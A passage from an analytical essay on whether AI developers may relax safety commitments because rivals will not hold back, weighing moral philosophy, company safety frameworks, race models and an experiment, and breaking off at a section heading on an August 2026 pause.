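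The developer could justify a higher figure only by limiting its sacrifice, as in the calculation that cut six weeks of security work to a week and a half. That method suits charity, where donors give up their own resources and it makes sense to ask how much they have already given. It doesn't suit decisions about endangering others, because a company that skips four and a half weeks of security work saves its own money by risking other people's lives.

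Norms about the dangers of a company's own models are therefore better understood as constraints, even if companies have to divide an acceptable level of risk among themselves. Other safety norms do assign shares of a joint project, such as paying for common research or helping smaller companies test their models. An industry-wide pause can involve both kinds of norm. If its purpose is to give governments time to prepare, one company's pause may achieve nothing once the rest refuse. But if a company's next model would be too dangerous to train, the company has to wait whatever the others do.

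| Norm | Kind | What a developer may do if rivals don't comply |
|---|---|---|
| Don't train or release a model without adequate safeguards | Constraint | Build a safer model or wait, but not lower the standard to match theirs |
| Protect dangerous models from theft | Constraint | Keep fewer or less capable models if it can't afford the protection |
| Pay for shared safety research | Joint project | Pay its fair share, and more if the extra is cheap and useful, or nothing if the project can't succeed |
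| Pause to give governments time | Joint project | Resume if pausing alone is pointless and its own models meet the constraints |

A company might object that a constraint is pointless if its rivals will cause the same harm anyway. Finley discusses a similar excuse. Six children are drowning, and three swimmers, who can each save at most three, should save two each. Smith and Jones do nothing, so the third swimmer saves three. Jones then argues that his idleness made no difference to her, because if he had helped and Smith hadn't, he and she would have saved three each. Smith can make the same argument, yet together they have plainly added to her burden.

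Finley answers with a theory of causation that Alvin Goldman developed to explain why voters are responsible for election results. On this theory, everyone who pushes towards a result contributes to it, even if it would have happened without them. If two companies' models give a terrorist the same help, both companies contribute to the attack, so neither can use its low marginal risk to show that it played no part in the harm.

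Many philosophers think it is sometimes permissible to break a constraint to prevent a much greater harm. A developer relies on this kind of exception when it claims it must stay ahead because a less careful company would otherwise take its place. The unfairness of its competitive position is not evidence that the greater harm is likely.

### When a developer may do less

The best reason for doing less than a fair share is that the share would be useless, as Jason's lone protest would be. Valentini also describes John, a British shopkeeper who would delay refurbishing his shop to fund a campaign against poverty, but can be virtually certain that too few others will support it. Valentini thinks that justice then permits him to do nothing. Chahboun's doctoral thesis, *Art of the Possible?*, supports the related point that a collective duty can be divided among individuals only if they can reasonably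 expect the others to comply.

Valentini limits this permission in several ways. Mere doubt about whether others will join isn't enough to justify it. Unless doing so is clearly pointless, John should also show that he is willing to do his share, because otherwise people who would all have cooperated may each conclude that nobody else will. People who helped cause an injustice may have to campaign against it even without hope of success, if that is the most credible way to express regret. And since John has saved some money, he can afford to give more to people in need. Likewise, a developer whose research project has collapsed still has its $10 million and could spend it on testing its own models.

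In chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes made the classic argument for doing less when others do not comply. His laws of nature are rules for living in peace, such as keeping agreements. He held that they always bind in conscience, meaning people must want them to take effect, but bind in conduct only where others can be relied on to follow them. Someone who kept every promise when nobody else did would make himself "a prey to others" and ruin himself. Hobbes thought the laws couldn't require this, because their purpose is to keep people alive. He added that someone who is sufficiently assured that others will follow the rules, and still breaks them, is seeking war.

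This applies to some of what developers could do for each other. A company that shares its security research with rivals who share nothing may only help them overtake it. But even the obligation in conscience requires what Hobbes called for, a sincere and constant effort, and not just regret. A company that claims it would slow down if others did, while lobbying against any law that would make the others slow down, doesn't meet that obligation.

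People have what Rawls calls the natural duty of justice even if they never agreed to it. In *A Theory of Justice*, he says that it requires them to support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them. It also requires them to help establish just arrangements that don't exist yet, at least when they can do so without too much sacrifice. The first requirement has no such exception. Rawls makes a similar exception to the duty to help people in danger, but none to the duty not to harm or injure others.

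A fair law holding every developer to the same safety standard would be one of the arrangements Rawls has in mind, or close to one. Supporting such a law usually costs a company much less than pausing alone, so it would be hard for a company to argue that the cost is too high. Amodei's proposals for legislation are the kind of step this duty requires, provided that the resulting law would be just.

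Losing market position does real harm, but rarely the kind Hobbes meant, which was the loss of life. A company that falls from first place to third loses customers and influence, and one that goes bankrupt costs its investors money they had chosen to risk. Its employees may suffer too, though most can find other work. The strongest reply is that training new models costs so much that a company which falls behind may lose its investors and never catch up. If so, falling behind could ruin the company, but nobody in it would die as a result.

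Rawls's phrase "too much cost" covers losses less severe than ruin. A large and lasting loss of market position could excuse a company from an expensive joint project, but a slow quarter probably couldn't.

The answer changes when third parties bear the risk. Suppose two climbers race up a mountain, and each leaves his ropes behind because the other has. They endanger only themselves, and neither can complain much that the other ignores a rule they have both dropped. Hobbes's exception is easiest to accept in cases like this, where the people who would benefit from someone's restraint refuse to show any themselves. But the public isn't racing against AI developers and hasn't broken a safety norm, and a developer doesn't need to endanger the public to protect itself from them.

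Hobbes might not have accepted this limit in every case. He thought people with no government to protect them may do whatever they judge necessary to survive. Governments in an arms race are closer to that condition than a company protected by courts and police is.

Rawls's exception covers costs "to ourselves", so it lets people decide how much they will give up for a good cause, but not how much danger others should accept to spare them that loss. In the invented example from the start, when developer A leads, the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1% if A complies fully and 0.8% if it complies in part. If a catastrophe would kill a million people and A would keep the lead either way, partial compliance means 7,000 more expected deaths each year. A can't reasonably weigh its market share against those deaths. If full compliance would make A lose the lead, the result would be different, but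 A would then have to justify partial compliance by the danger to the public, not by its own losses.

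## The argument that holding back hands the lead to less careful developers

A developer can argue that partial compliance protects the public, because if it held back, a less careful developer would take its place. If this displacement is likely enough, a company could leave the public worse off by fully meeting its safety norm.

The fullest official statement of this argument came with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Anthropic kept the argument through four updates up to July. The company reasons that the total danger from AI depends on many developers. If one paused to build safeguards while others went on training and releasing models without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Responsible developers would also lose their ability to do safety research, so the world could end up less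 safe. Anthropic changed its policy in anticipation of this situation, which it says "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Amodei applies the argument to states. He thinks pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build the technology first.

When Anthropic announced the rewrite, it also gave a different reason, that some of the strongest safeguards may be impossible without collective action. It cited RAND's judgement that nobody can currently reach the highest of its five security levels. That might excuse a company for failing to protect a very dangerous model, but not for building one. The displacement argument gives a reason to build it anyway, which is that leaving it unbuilt would be worse.

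The argument has five premises:

1. If a careful developer holds back, its rivals won't.
2. One of those rivals will take its place.
3. That rival will be more dangerous.
4. A careful developer does good at the frontier that it couldn't do from behind.
5. What matters is the total risk, whoever causes it.

The conclusion is that a careful developer should sometimes do less than its safety norm requires. The claim about doing good at the frontier strengthens the argument, but the other four premises could support the conclusion without it.

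### Clauses about competitors in other frameworks

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has a narrower clause. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in some area of risk and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements for that area. It must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done so and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

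Google DeepMind's clause, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, was vaguer. The company wrote that some safeguards are worth much less to society unless everyone with similarly capable models adopts them, and that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others took similar steps. It didn't specify how many others would have to do so or how similar their steps would have to be.

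Meta's framework of February 2025 allowed for competitors' behavior less openly. Under it, Meta would stop developing a model if the model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. A model that gives attackers no more help than they could get elsewhere arguably doesn't enable anything uniquely, so another company's careless release could make it easier for Meta to continue.

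OpenAI's and Meta's clauses apply when the dangerous help is already available elsewhere, so withholding it achieves less. Google DeepMind's clause covers safeguards that work only if everyone uses them, such as an agreement to keep a technique secret. Anthropic goes further than all three by claiming that restraint does harm, because it expects the lead to pass to a less careful developer.

OpenAI's clause also takes effect only after a triggering event, whereas a company worried about displacement has to act before it loses the lead, when it can't yet be sure that it would. This makes the displacement argument harder to check. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than its rival is a useful limit, since two companies that both had this clause couldn't use it to undercut each other. But a third company with no safeguards would let both of them weaken theirs, and they would then have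 to rely on their own judgements of the overall risk.

### Whether rivals would hold back

Models, experiments and the record of recent pauses provide some evidence of how rivals react when a developer holds back, but their reaction also depends on what they want. People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer would rather race whatever the other does, but both would rather hold back together than race together. If so, both have good reason to sign an enforceable agreement.

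Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of Anthropic's new policy, strongly denies that present conditions fit this model. He believes that if one of the leading companies paused, some companies not far behind would see it as an opportunity rather than a warning. He doesn't set out their preferences in full, but the right-hand column below would fit his description.

| Outcome for a company that is slightly behind | Prisoner's dilemma | Company that mainly wants to catch up |
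|---|---|---|
| It races and the leader holds back | Best | Best |
| Both hold back | Second | Third |
| Both race | Third | Second |
| It holds back and the leader races | Worst | Worst |

A company with the preferences on the right would reject even an enforceable agreement to pause, because the agreement would keep it in second place. If Karnofsky is right, it makes little sense to accuse Anthropic of being the first to abandon a bargain, since there was no bargain that everyone wanted.

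His claim matters less for a company deciding whether to pause alone. In both columns, the company behind races if the leader holds back. One company's restraint would directly lead another to hold back only if the second preferred to do so whenever the first did. Some developers may have that preference, but the argument requires only one capable rival that doesn't.

Preferences can also change. A company that came to believe the race might kill its own customers would probably prefer a joint pause to a joint race. Negotiators could also offer trailing companies a pause that began only once they had caught up, although the leader might not like it. Karnofsky accepts that conditions may change, and says he wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide slowdown looked like a real alternative.

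The claim that rivals won't hold back is in some tension with another part of Anthropic's case for itself. Amodei believes in a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice and its competitors copy it. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic also credits its first safety policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within a few months.

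Rivals might well copy a practice that attracts staff but refuse to copy one that delays them by two months. If so, the risk of losing the lead to less careful developers excuses a company only for skipping the parts of a norm that would slow it down significantly. It doesn't excuse publishing a vague risk report or letting too many employees copy the model weights, because doing better would hardly have delayed the company.

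### Who takes the place, and whether they are worse

A company can lose customers without losing the lead. If it delays a model by six weeks, some customers will switch to a competitor and others will wait. The competitor may also hire some of the company's staff or buy chips the company would have bought. But the competitor becomes more likely to build the next dangerous system first only if these gains, or the lost time, are large enough to put it ahead.

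A delay by the leader may even slow its rivals, to the extent that they advance by copying its work. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that Amodei described highly restricted computing clusters meant to make Anthropic's model designs harder to steal. This precaution makes sense only if other developers could use the designs to move faster.

The rival most likely to take the lead may also not be the one people fear most. Amodei himself estimates that the leading American developers are closer to one another than to the major Chinese ones. A short delay is therefore more likely to hand the lead to another American company than to a Chinese one. That company might be less careful, but it works under much the same laws and isn't an authoritarian state. A developer hasn't yet made its case if it points to how close one rival is to show that it would lose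 the lead, and to how dangerous a different rival is to show that losing it would be terrible.

It is hard to tell which developers are more careful. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to compare its competitors' safety measures with its own. It knows its own safeguards in detail, including many it has never published, but it cannot see its rivals' unpublished safeguards. Each company is therefore likely to underestimate the others' safeguards, even if it is honest.

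A careful developer can also become less careful. Suppose that A, the more careful developer, skips some tests this year to keep up with C, and C responds by skipping some of its own. Next year A has to skip more. A might justify each cut by saying that it is much safer than C, but each cut makes that less true. If A ends up as dangerous as C, it no longer matters to the public which of them is ahead, and A has lost its reason for cutting safeguards.

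Anthropic's promises have already moved in this direction, since it no longer pledges to keep absolute risk acceptable whatever its rivals do. This doesn't show that its models are more dangerous than they would have been under the old policy. The company says it can still pause when its policy doesn't require it, and its postponed training run shows that it will sometimes accept a delay. But a company that relies on being the careful one should be able to say how much it could lower its standards before it no longer counted as careful.

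Every company can make this argument. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. Amodei and some of his colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, and Musk later founded xAI. The founders had various motives, but several of them thought they would be more responsible than the people already in the lead. Google now has at least three serious competitors that it did not have in 2015.

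Developers can't all be right that their competitors are less careful. If company A believes that the yearly risk from its own work is 0.8% and from company B's is 3%, while B believes the reverse, both will cut corners to stay ahead, and at least one will be making the public less safe by its own standard. An outsider who doesn't know which company is right should give little weight to either company's opinion of itself.

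GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures. On balance, it still thinks a company should be honest about its constraints rather than keep commitments it won't follow. Both points seem right, but a developer that counts the benefits of setting a good example should also count the harm of giving other companies an excuse when it makes the argument publicly.

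### The benefits of staying in front

Amodei thinks a company at the frontier can develop safety methods that others adopt, attract talented people to responsible work, and give the public detailed information about the risks. He denies that this strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Anthropic has some evidence for his view. It developed better misuse filters to meet its own standard for protecting against chemical and biological weapons, and some other companies have since introduced similar filters for biological weapons. Anthropic also believes that the ideas behind voluntary frameworks like its own informed laws in California, New York and the European Union.

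Karnofsky adds that a company winning a race can propose a draw more credibly than one that is losing, because everyone will suspect the losing company of trying to stop the others from getting further ahead. He also worries that a pause now would look like a false alarm. Developers can no longer show convincingly that the risks are low, but they can't show that the risks are high either, so a company that paused might fail to persuade governments while helping its competitors raise money and recruit.

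A company can do much of this good without being first, though. It can publish safety research from third place, and researchers can learn a great deal about dangerous behaviour from models that are a few months old. In a footnote, Amodei accepts that his Race to the Top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. A company that falls behind therefore loses the difference between a leader's influence and a close follower's, which may be much smaller than its total influence. The loss would be larger if the worst problems appeared only in the most capable models, because a follower would then find them too late to warn anyone.

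Amodei also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI. If Anthropic's progress pushes its rivals to hurry, the company would be partly responsible for the carelessness that it cites as its reason for staying ahead.

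Anthropic's effect on its competitors' pace is the hardest of its benefits and harms to measure. The company can list the laws and filters it influenced, but nobody can observe how quickly its competitors would have moved without it. Amodei says the company's record validates its strategy overall, though he admits to many mistakes. The record is consistent with his view, but also with the view that Anthropic somewhat improved every company's safeguards while giving them all less time to work.

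### "If I don't, someone else will"

Philosophers debated the general form of this argument long before AI companies existed. Jonathan Glover's paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) discusses the excuses that somebody else would do the same thing anyway and that one's own contribution is too small to matter. Against the second excuse, he imagines a hundred armed bandits robbing a hundred villagers, who each have a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so no bandit seems to have harmed anyone, but the villagers have lost their lunch. Developers who each consider their own share of the danger negligible could together do serious harm in the same way.

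The excuse that somebody else would do it is harder to answer, at least for people who judge acts by their results. If another company would sell the same dangerous model to the same terrorist, refusing to sell it doesn't protect the victims. Glover considers the principle, which he names after the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that people should refuse to take part in evil even if it will happen anyway. He is wary of it because people who follow it may care more about their own moral purity than about what happens to others. But a refusal may have side effects, such as encouraging other people to refuse and stopping the person who refuses from getting used to doing wrong.

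Developers need a stronger claim than the one Glover discusses. If someone equally dangerous would take A's place, the public gains nothing whether A holds back or rushes ahead. A can claim to be protecting people by rushing only if its replacement would be more dangerous.

Bernard Williams described a case like this in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George is a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. He badly needs work, and someone offers him a job developing them. If he turns it down, it will go to another chemist who will pursue the research with more zeal. Williams complained that utilitarians find it obvious that George should accept. In his view, utilitarians treat George's deepest convictions as one more preference to weigh, even though those convictions are what make his actions his own.

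Few people would put an AI company's integrity above preventing a catastrophe. But the argument for George taking the job would also let anyone slightly less zealous than the next applicant take any job, however terrible, and claim to be reducing the harm. George may also have to become as zealous as his rival to keep the job, because his employer can replace him if it notices that he is working slowly.

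Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) supports both sides. In one example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither can claim that the other's shot makes his own harmless. Parfit concluded that an act that makes no difference by itself can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. Like Finley's theory of causation, this conclusion counts against two equally dangerous developers that each use the other as an excuse.

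But Parfit also thought that people should consider whether someone else would take their place. He imagined four people who can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform. If one of the four leaves to save ten people elsewhere, a fifth will step in and the miners will still survive, so the one who can save the ten should plainly go. William MacAskill applied similar reasoning to careers in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), arguing that much of the harm done in some morally controversial jobs would occur no matter who held them.

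So the displacement argument isn't wrong just because it relies on what others will do. If A's presence really lowers the danger, Parfit's example of the two gunmen doesn't show that A is acting wrongly. The remaining objection is that A is itself endangering people, unlike the rescuer who leaves the platform. If norms about the dangers of a company's own models are constraints, a company needs to show that breaking one would prevent a much greater harm, not just slightly reduce total risk.

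Amodei seems to accept some limit of this kind. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. But if only total risk mattered and its rivals were going to continue, Anthropic should still carry on as long as its models were slightly less dangerous than theirs. His promise to stop makes more sense if there are some things a company shouldn't do even when its rivals would do them worse.

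### How much restraint changes the odds

The invented example from the start shows how large the chance of displacement has to be. The yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1% if A leads and complies fully, 0.8% if A leads and complies in part, and 3% if C leads. Let q be the chance that C leads when A complies in part, and p the chance that C leads when A complies fully. The total risk, in per cent, is then

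partial compliance: (1 − q) × 0.8 + q × 3

full compliance: (1 − p) × 0.1 + p × 3

Suppose partial compliance is certain to keep A in the lead, so that q is zero and the risk is 0.8%. The risk under full compliance is 0.1 + 2.9p percent, which is lower as long as p is below 0.7 / 2.9, or about 24%. If full compliance gives C a 10% chance of taking the lead, the risk is 0.39%, about half the risk under partial compliance. If it gives C a 40% chance, the risk is 1.26%, and partial compliance is better.

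A careful developer is rarely certain of its lead, however much it hurries. If C has a 30% chance of leading anyway, partial compliance brings a total risk of 1.46%, and full compliance is better as long as p stays below about 47%. In general, the limit is

p < q + (1 − q) × 0.24

A should comply fully unless doing so would reduce its chance of leading by more than about a quarter of that chance. The largest acceptable drop is 24 percentage points if A is otherwise certain to lead, and 17 points if its chance is only 70%.

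The limit depends heavily on the other numbers. The table below again assumes that partial compliance would certainly keep A in the lead.

| Change to the example | Full compliance is better if C's chance of leading stays below |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| C's yearly risk is 10% instead of 3% | 7% |
| C's yearly risk is 1% instead of 3% | 78% |
| A's partial compliance slips until its yearly risk is 2% | 66% |
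| A complies fully for one year and then partly for four, but if it loses the lead, C keeps it for all five | 6% |
| A must at least halve the total risk to justify partial compliance | 52% |

The displacement argument is strongest in the case where C keeps the lead for five years. A gains one year of greater safety but risks five years of greater danger, so even a small chance of losing the lead can outweigh the benefit. A company that fears it could never catch up should say so, because a permanent loss justifies much more caution about pausing than a temporary one. The row about halving the risk reflects the view that a company shouldn't endanger people unless it prevents a much greater harm. Applying this view more than doubles the limit, although the factor of two is arbitrary.

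The answer also depends on who else is in the race. Suppose a third developer, B, is close behind A and almost as careful, with a yearly risk of 1%. Full compliance would leave A with a 45% chance of leading, B with 50% and C with 5%. A would probably lose the lead, but the total risk would be about 0.7%, still slightly below the 0.8% from partial compliance. If B were as dangerous as C, the total would be about 1.7%, and partial compliance would be safer. A company that assumes it could lose the lead only to C would therefore reach the wrong answer whenever its closest rival was fairly careful.

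A developer could estimate these chances from the size of its lead. If it were equally likely to be anywhere from zero to twelve weeks ahead of its nearest rival, it would lose the lead half the time by delaying six weeks. If it knew it was at least eight weeks ahead, it would keep the lead after the same delay, provided the rival didn't speed up. Real leads are harder to measure, because companies keep their best models secret for a time and one may be ahead in programming while another is ahead in biology. But a company that decides to cut a safeguard to stay in front must already have some belief, written or not, about these odds.

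No developer publishes an estimate of how much more likely a rival would be to take the lead if the developer waited. Even Anthropic's marginal-risk procedure, which calls for a comparison with rivals, doesn't require one. Such an estimate would be rough, and a company might have good reason to show the details only to an outside evaluator. But without one, outsiders can't tell whether full compliance would raise a worse rival's chances by five percentage points or by fifty. In the basic example, a developer has reason to comply fully if the increase is five points, but not if it is fifty.

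## What models, experiments and recent pauses show about restraint

When one developer holds back, its rivals can slow down too, carry on as before or speed up to take the lead. Researchers have studied these responses with mathematical models of races and an experiment on paid volunteers. OpenAI's decision to pause some of its training in August 2026 provided a real case.

### A race in which caution costs speed

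Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score wins, and the winner's safety determines the chance of disaster:

score = c − s

chance of disaster = 1 − s

A team can therefore win by being skilled or by being careless. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a number µ, so a high µ means skill matters more than cutting corners. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so it doesn't care who wins if e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

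Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But with n teams it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has only made a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when

s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

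Teams take full precautions if this comes to 1 or more. Adding teams or enmity makes them less careful.

The model gives its clearest answer about how a rival responds when everyone knows everyone's capability. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the second team. The second team can win by setting its safety just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e). It is content to stay behind only if

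s ≤ Δ / e

So a lead lets a team be safer, but only up to a point. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader can set its safety at 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If it raised its safety to 0.5, the second team would displace it and win with a safety level just under 0.2, and the chance of disaster would rise to about 80%. If enmity were only 0.5, the leader could raise its safety to 0.6 without losing its place.

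The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Risk is lowest in every row when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', which surprised Armstrong and his co-authors. Knowing that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gives a team a reason to take more risk.

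These results depend on the strong assumptions that only one team can win, every precaution slows a team down, and nobody can punish a careless team. At full enmity, a team would also rather accept an 80% chance of disaster than let a rival succeed safely. Anyone who uses the model to argue that restraint is futile is therefore assuming that trailing developers dislike losing about as much as catastrophe.

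### How long a leader can wait

The teams in that model learn nothing from each other, whereas real followers copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a following one whose monthly progress has two sources:

follower's progress = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term represents copying. In Gan's main example, δ is about 0.11, so copying closes about 11% of the gap each month. Copying slows as the gap shrinks, so a leader that stops completely stays ahead for longer than its original lead.

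Gan assumes that a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, taking both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He calculates that copying would then have to supply 81% of the follower's initial progress. When he gives the follower as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, less than the six months it was behind.

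The leading American companies probably resemble that second case more than the first, since they are only a few months apart and can all buy enormous amounts of computing power. A company can't assume its rivals will stall if they can't copy its work. Gan also finds that the timing of a country's slowdown matters. In his example, some domestic safety rules lower the leader's own risk but raise the world's, because they delay the last stage of development and let the follower catch up when the systems are most capable.

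### When rivals would rather cooperate

A rival may also choose to hold back. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, which they wrote while at OpenAI, ask when it would be in a company's interest to do so. Suppose a company gets a if both it and its rival develop AI responsibly, b if only it does, c if only the rival does, and d if neither does. If p is the chance that the rival will be responsible, the company should be responsible when

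p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Each letter corresponds to one of their five factors:

| Factor | What helps cooperation |
|---|---|
| High trust | A higher p, because companies expect each other to cooperate |
| Shared upside | A higher a, for instance if customers pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | A higher b, so that a company loses less if it is careful alone |
| Low advantage | A lower c, for instance if a regulator fines careless companies |
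| Shared downside | A lower d, so that everyone loses more if nobody is careful |

In a made-up case where a is 4, b is 0, c is 5 and d is 1, being responsible is worth 4p and being careless is worth 4p + 1, so the company will be careless however much it trusts its rival. If a fine lowers c to 3, trust starts to matter, and the company will be responsible as long as it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If customers then reward careful companies enough to raise b to 0.5, a 34% chance is enough.

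The trailing companies that Karnofsky describes prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. Askell and colleagues study cases where every company prefers restraint, so if Karnofsky is right, someone would have to change what the trailing companies gain from racing before trust could help.

Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but admit this may be false, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and from the market's reaction. They also treat companies as if they cared only about profit, although they don't believe this, and warn that treating companies this way can make it true. Finally, they consider only a single decision, whereas companies that deal with each other repeatedly have more reason to cooperate, because a rival can retaliate later.

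The models divide companies into those that cooperate and those that don't, an acknowledged simplification, since real cooperation comes in degrees. This is a particular problem for partial compliance. If the norm is six weeks of security work and a company does three, its rivals may see it as a partner making an effort or as a cheat. A company that wants rivals to copy its restraint has to make that restraint visible, and it helps if everyone has agreed beforehand how much is enough.

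In *Racing to the Precipice*, information about capability makes races more dangerous. Visibility can still support trust, which depends on knowing how others behave. An inspector could confirm that a company's safeguards are running without revealing how good its next model is. But the two kinds of information are hard to separate completely, because rivals can learn what a model can do from a detailed account of why it needs strong safeguards.

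### What penalties add to promises

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies promises that carry a penalty for breaking them. In the paper's model, companies race in pairs over many rounds towards a large prize. In each round a company can act safely, which costs money, or unsafely, which makes it 1.5 times as fast in the main example. An unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. The simulation contains 100 companies, which tend to copy those that are doing well.

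In this model, if both companies race, they reach the prize 1.5 times as fast but keep it only if there is no disaster. If the risk of disaster is r, they are better off racing when 1.5 × (1 − r) is more than 1, which means r is below about 33%. Between 33% and 78%, they would all do better if they all acted safely, but they still drift into racing. Above 78%, they learn to act safely without any help.

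Han and colleagues then let companies sign a safety agreement with their partner. Some companies sign honestly, some sign and cheat, and some refuse. Another type signs if its partner does, keeps its word, slows down a partner that cheats, and races against a partner that refused to sign. This type does best when the risk is in the lower part of the range from 33% to 78%. Companies that act safely without signing do best at higher risks, and companies that openly refuse to sign and race do best at lower risks.

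The penalty has to be effective. In one version of the model, punishing a cheat slows the punisher by 0.3 units and the cheat by 1 unit. In another, it slows each of them by 1 unit, and some cheats survive. The results are similar when a regulator punishes cheats, and a weaker penalty again leaves more unsafe behaviour in the middle range. The model also allows a comparison between agreements and penalties for all unsafe behaviour, whether or not anyone promised to avoid it. If those penalties are strong and slow the punisher only slightly, they stop companies from racing even when the risk is below 33%, which counts as a loss in the model.

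That verdict depends on who suffers from a disaster. In the model, a company that has a disaster loses its own winnings, and nobody else is harmed. Racing would therefore count as the better outcome even with a 20% chance of catastrophe. Nobody would accept that if the catastrophe killed members of the public. The case against penalising every unsafe company is much weaker for disasters that would harm outsiders.

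Companies with frontier safety frameworks could also take too much comfort from the paper's title. A framework is usually a promise to the public that a company makes without needing a partner to sign, and no rival can slow the company down if it breaks that promise. The model supports voluntary agreements with enforceable penalties, such as contracts. Askell and colleagues similarly note that the American nuclear industry's own inspection body has a better reputation than a comparable scheme in the chemical industry, possibly because the nuclear body works with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions.

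### An experiment with paired players

The models rest on assumptions about how people respond to incentives. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually behave. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and based their main analysis on 2,888 choices by 338 of those. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant.

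In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately. If only one player chose it, that player received 2.4 units and the other received 0.6. If both chose it, they received 2 each, compared with 1 each if both chose Safe. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

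The table compares what players did with what they could expect to earn in a race of nine rounds, the average length under the rules.

| Maximum risk | Each player's expected earnings if both always choose Safe | If both always choose Unsafe | Actual share of Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Players chose Unsafe more than half the time, even when both would have lost nearly everything by racing each other. Unsafe was tempting because a single Unsafe move was enough to beat an opponent who always chose Safe. At the highest risk, a player who made one such move against that opponent could expect about 99 units.

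The researchers preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. Players in the 90% group were no safer than those in the 60% group, and people's general willingness to gamble didn't predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group later. They then looked for other patterns, so their remaining findings are tentative until tested again.

The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest analysis, when a player had just chosen Safe and the race was at an average position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent as after a safe one. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. In the analysis the researchers had planned beforehand, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless overall than others, the effect was smaller and narrowly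 missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each additional step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers excluded players' first moves (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, being ahead slightly raised the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again.

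The experiment is mildly encouraging for a developer considering restraint. Players were somewhat more likely to choose Safe after their opponent had done so, which counts against the view that rivals always exploit restraint. But many still chose Unsafe after a safe move, and the researchers caution that they haven't shown that one move caused the next. The game also leaves out much of the real problem. Players risked only their own pay, nobody could stop entirely, and choosing Safe still moved them along at two-thirds of full speed. A company that halts a training run gives up much more progress than that for as long as the halt lasts.

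### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

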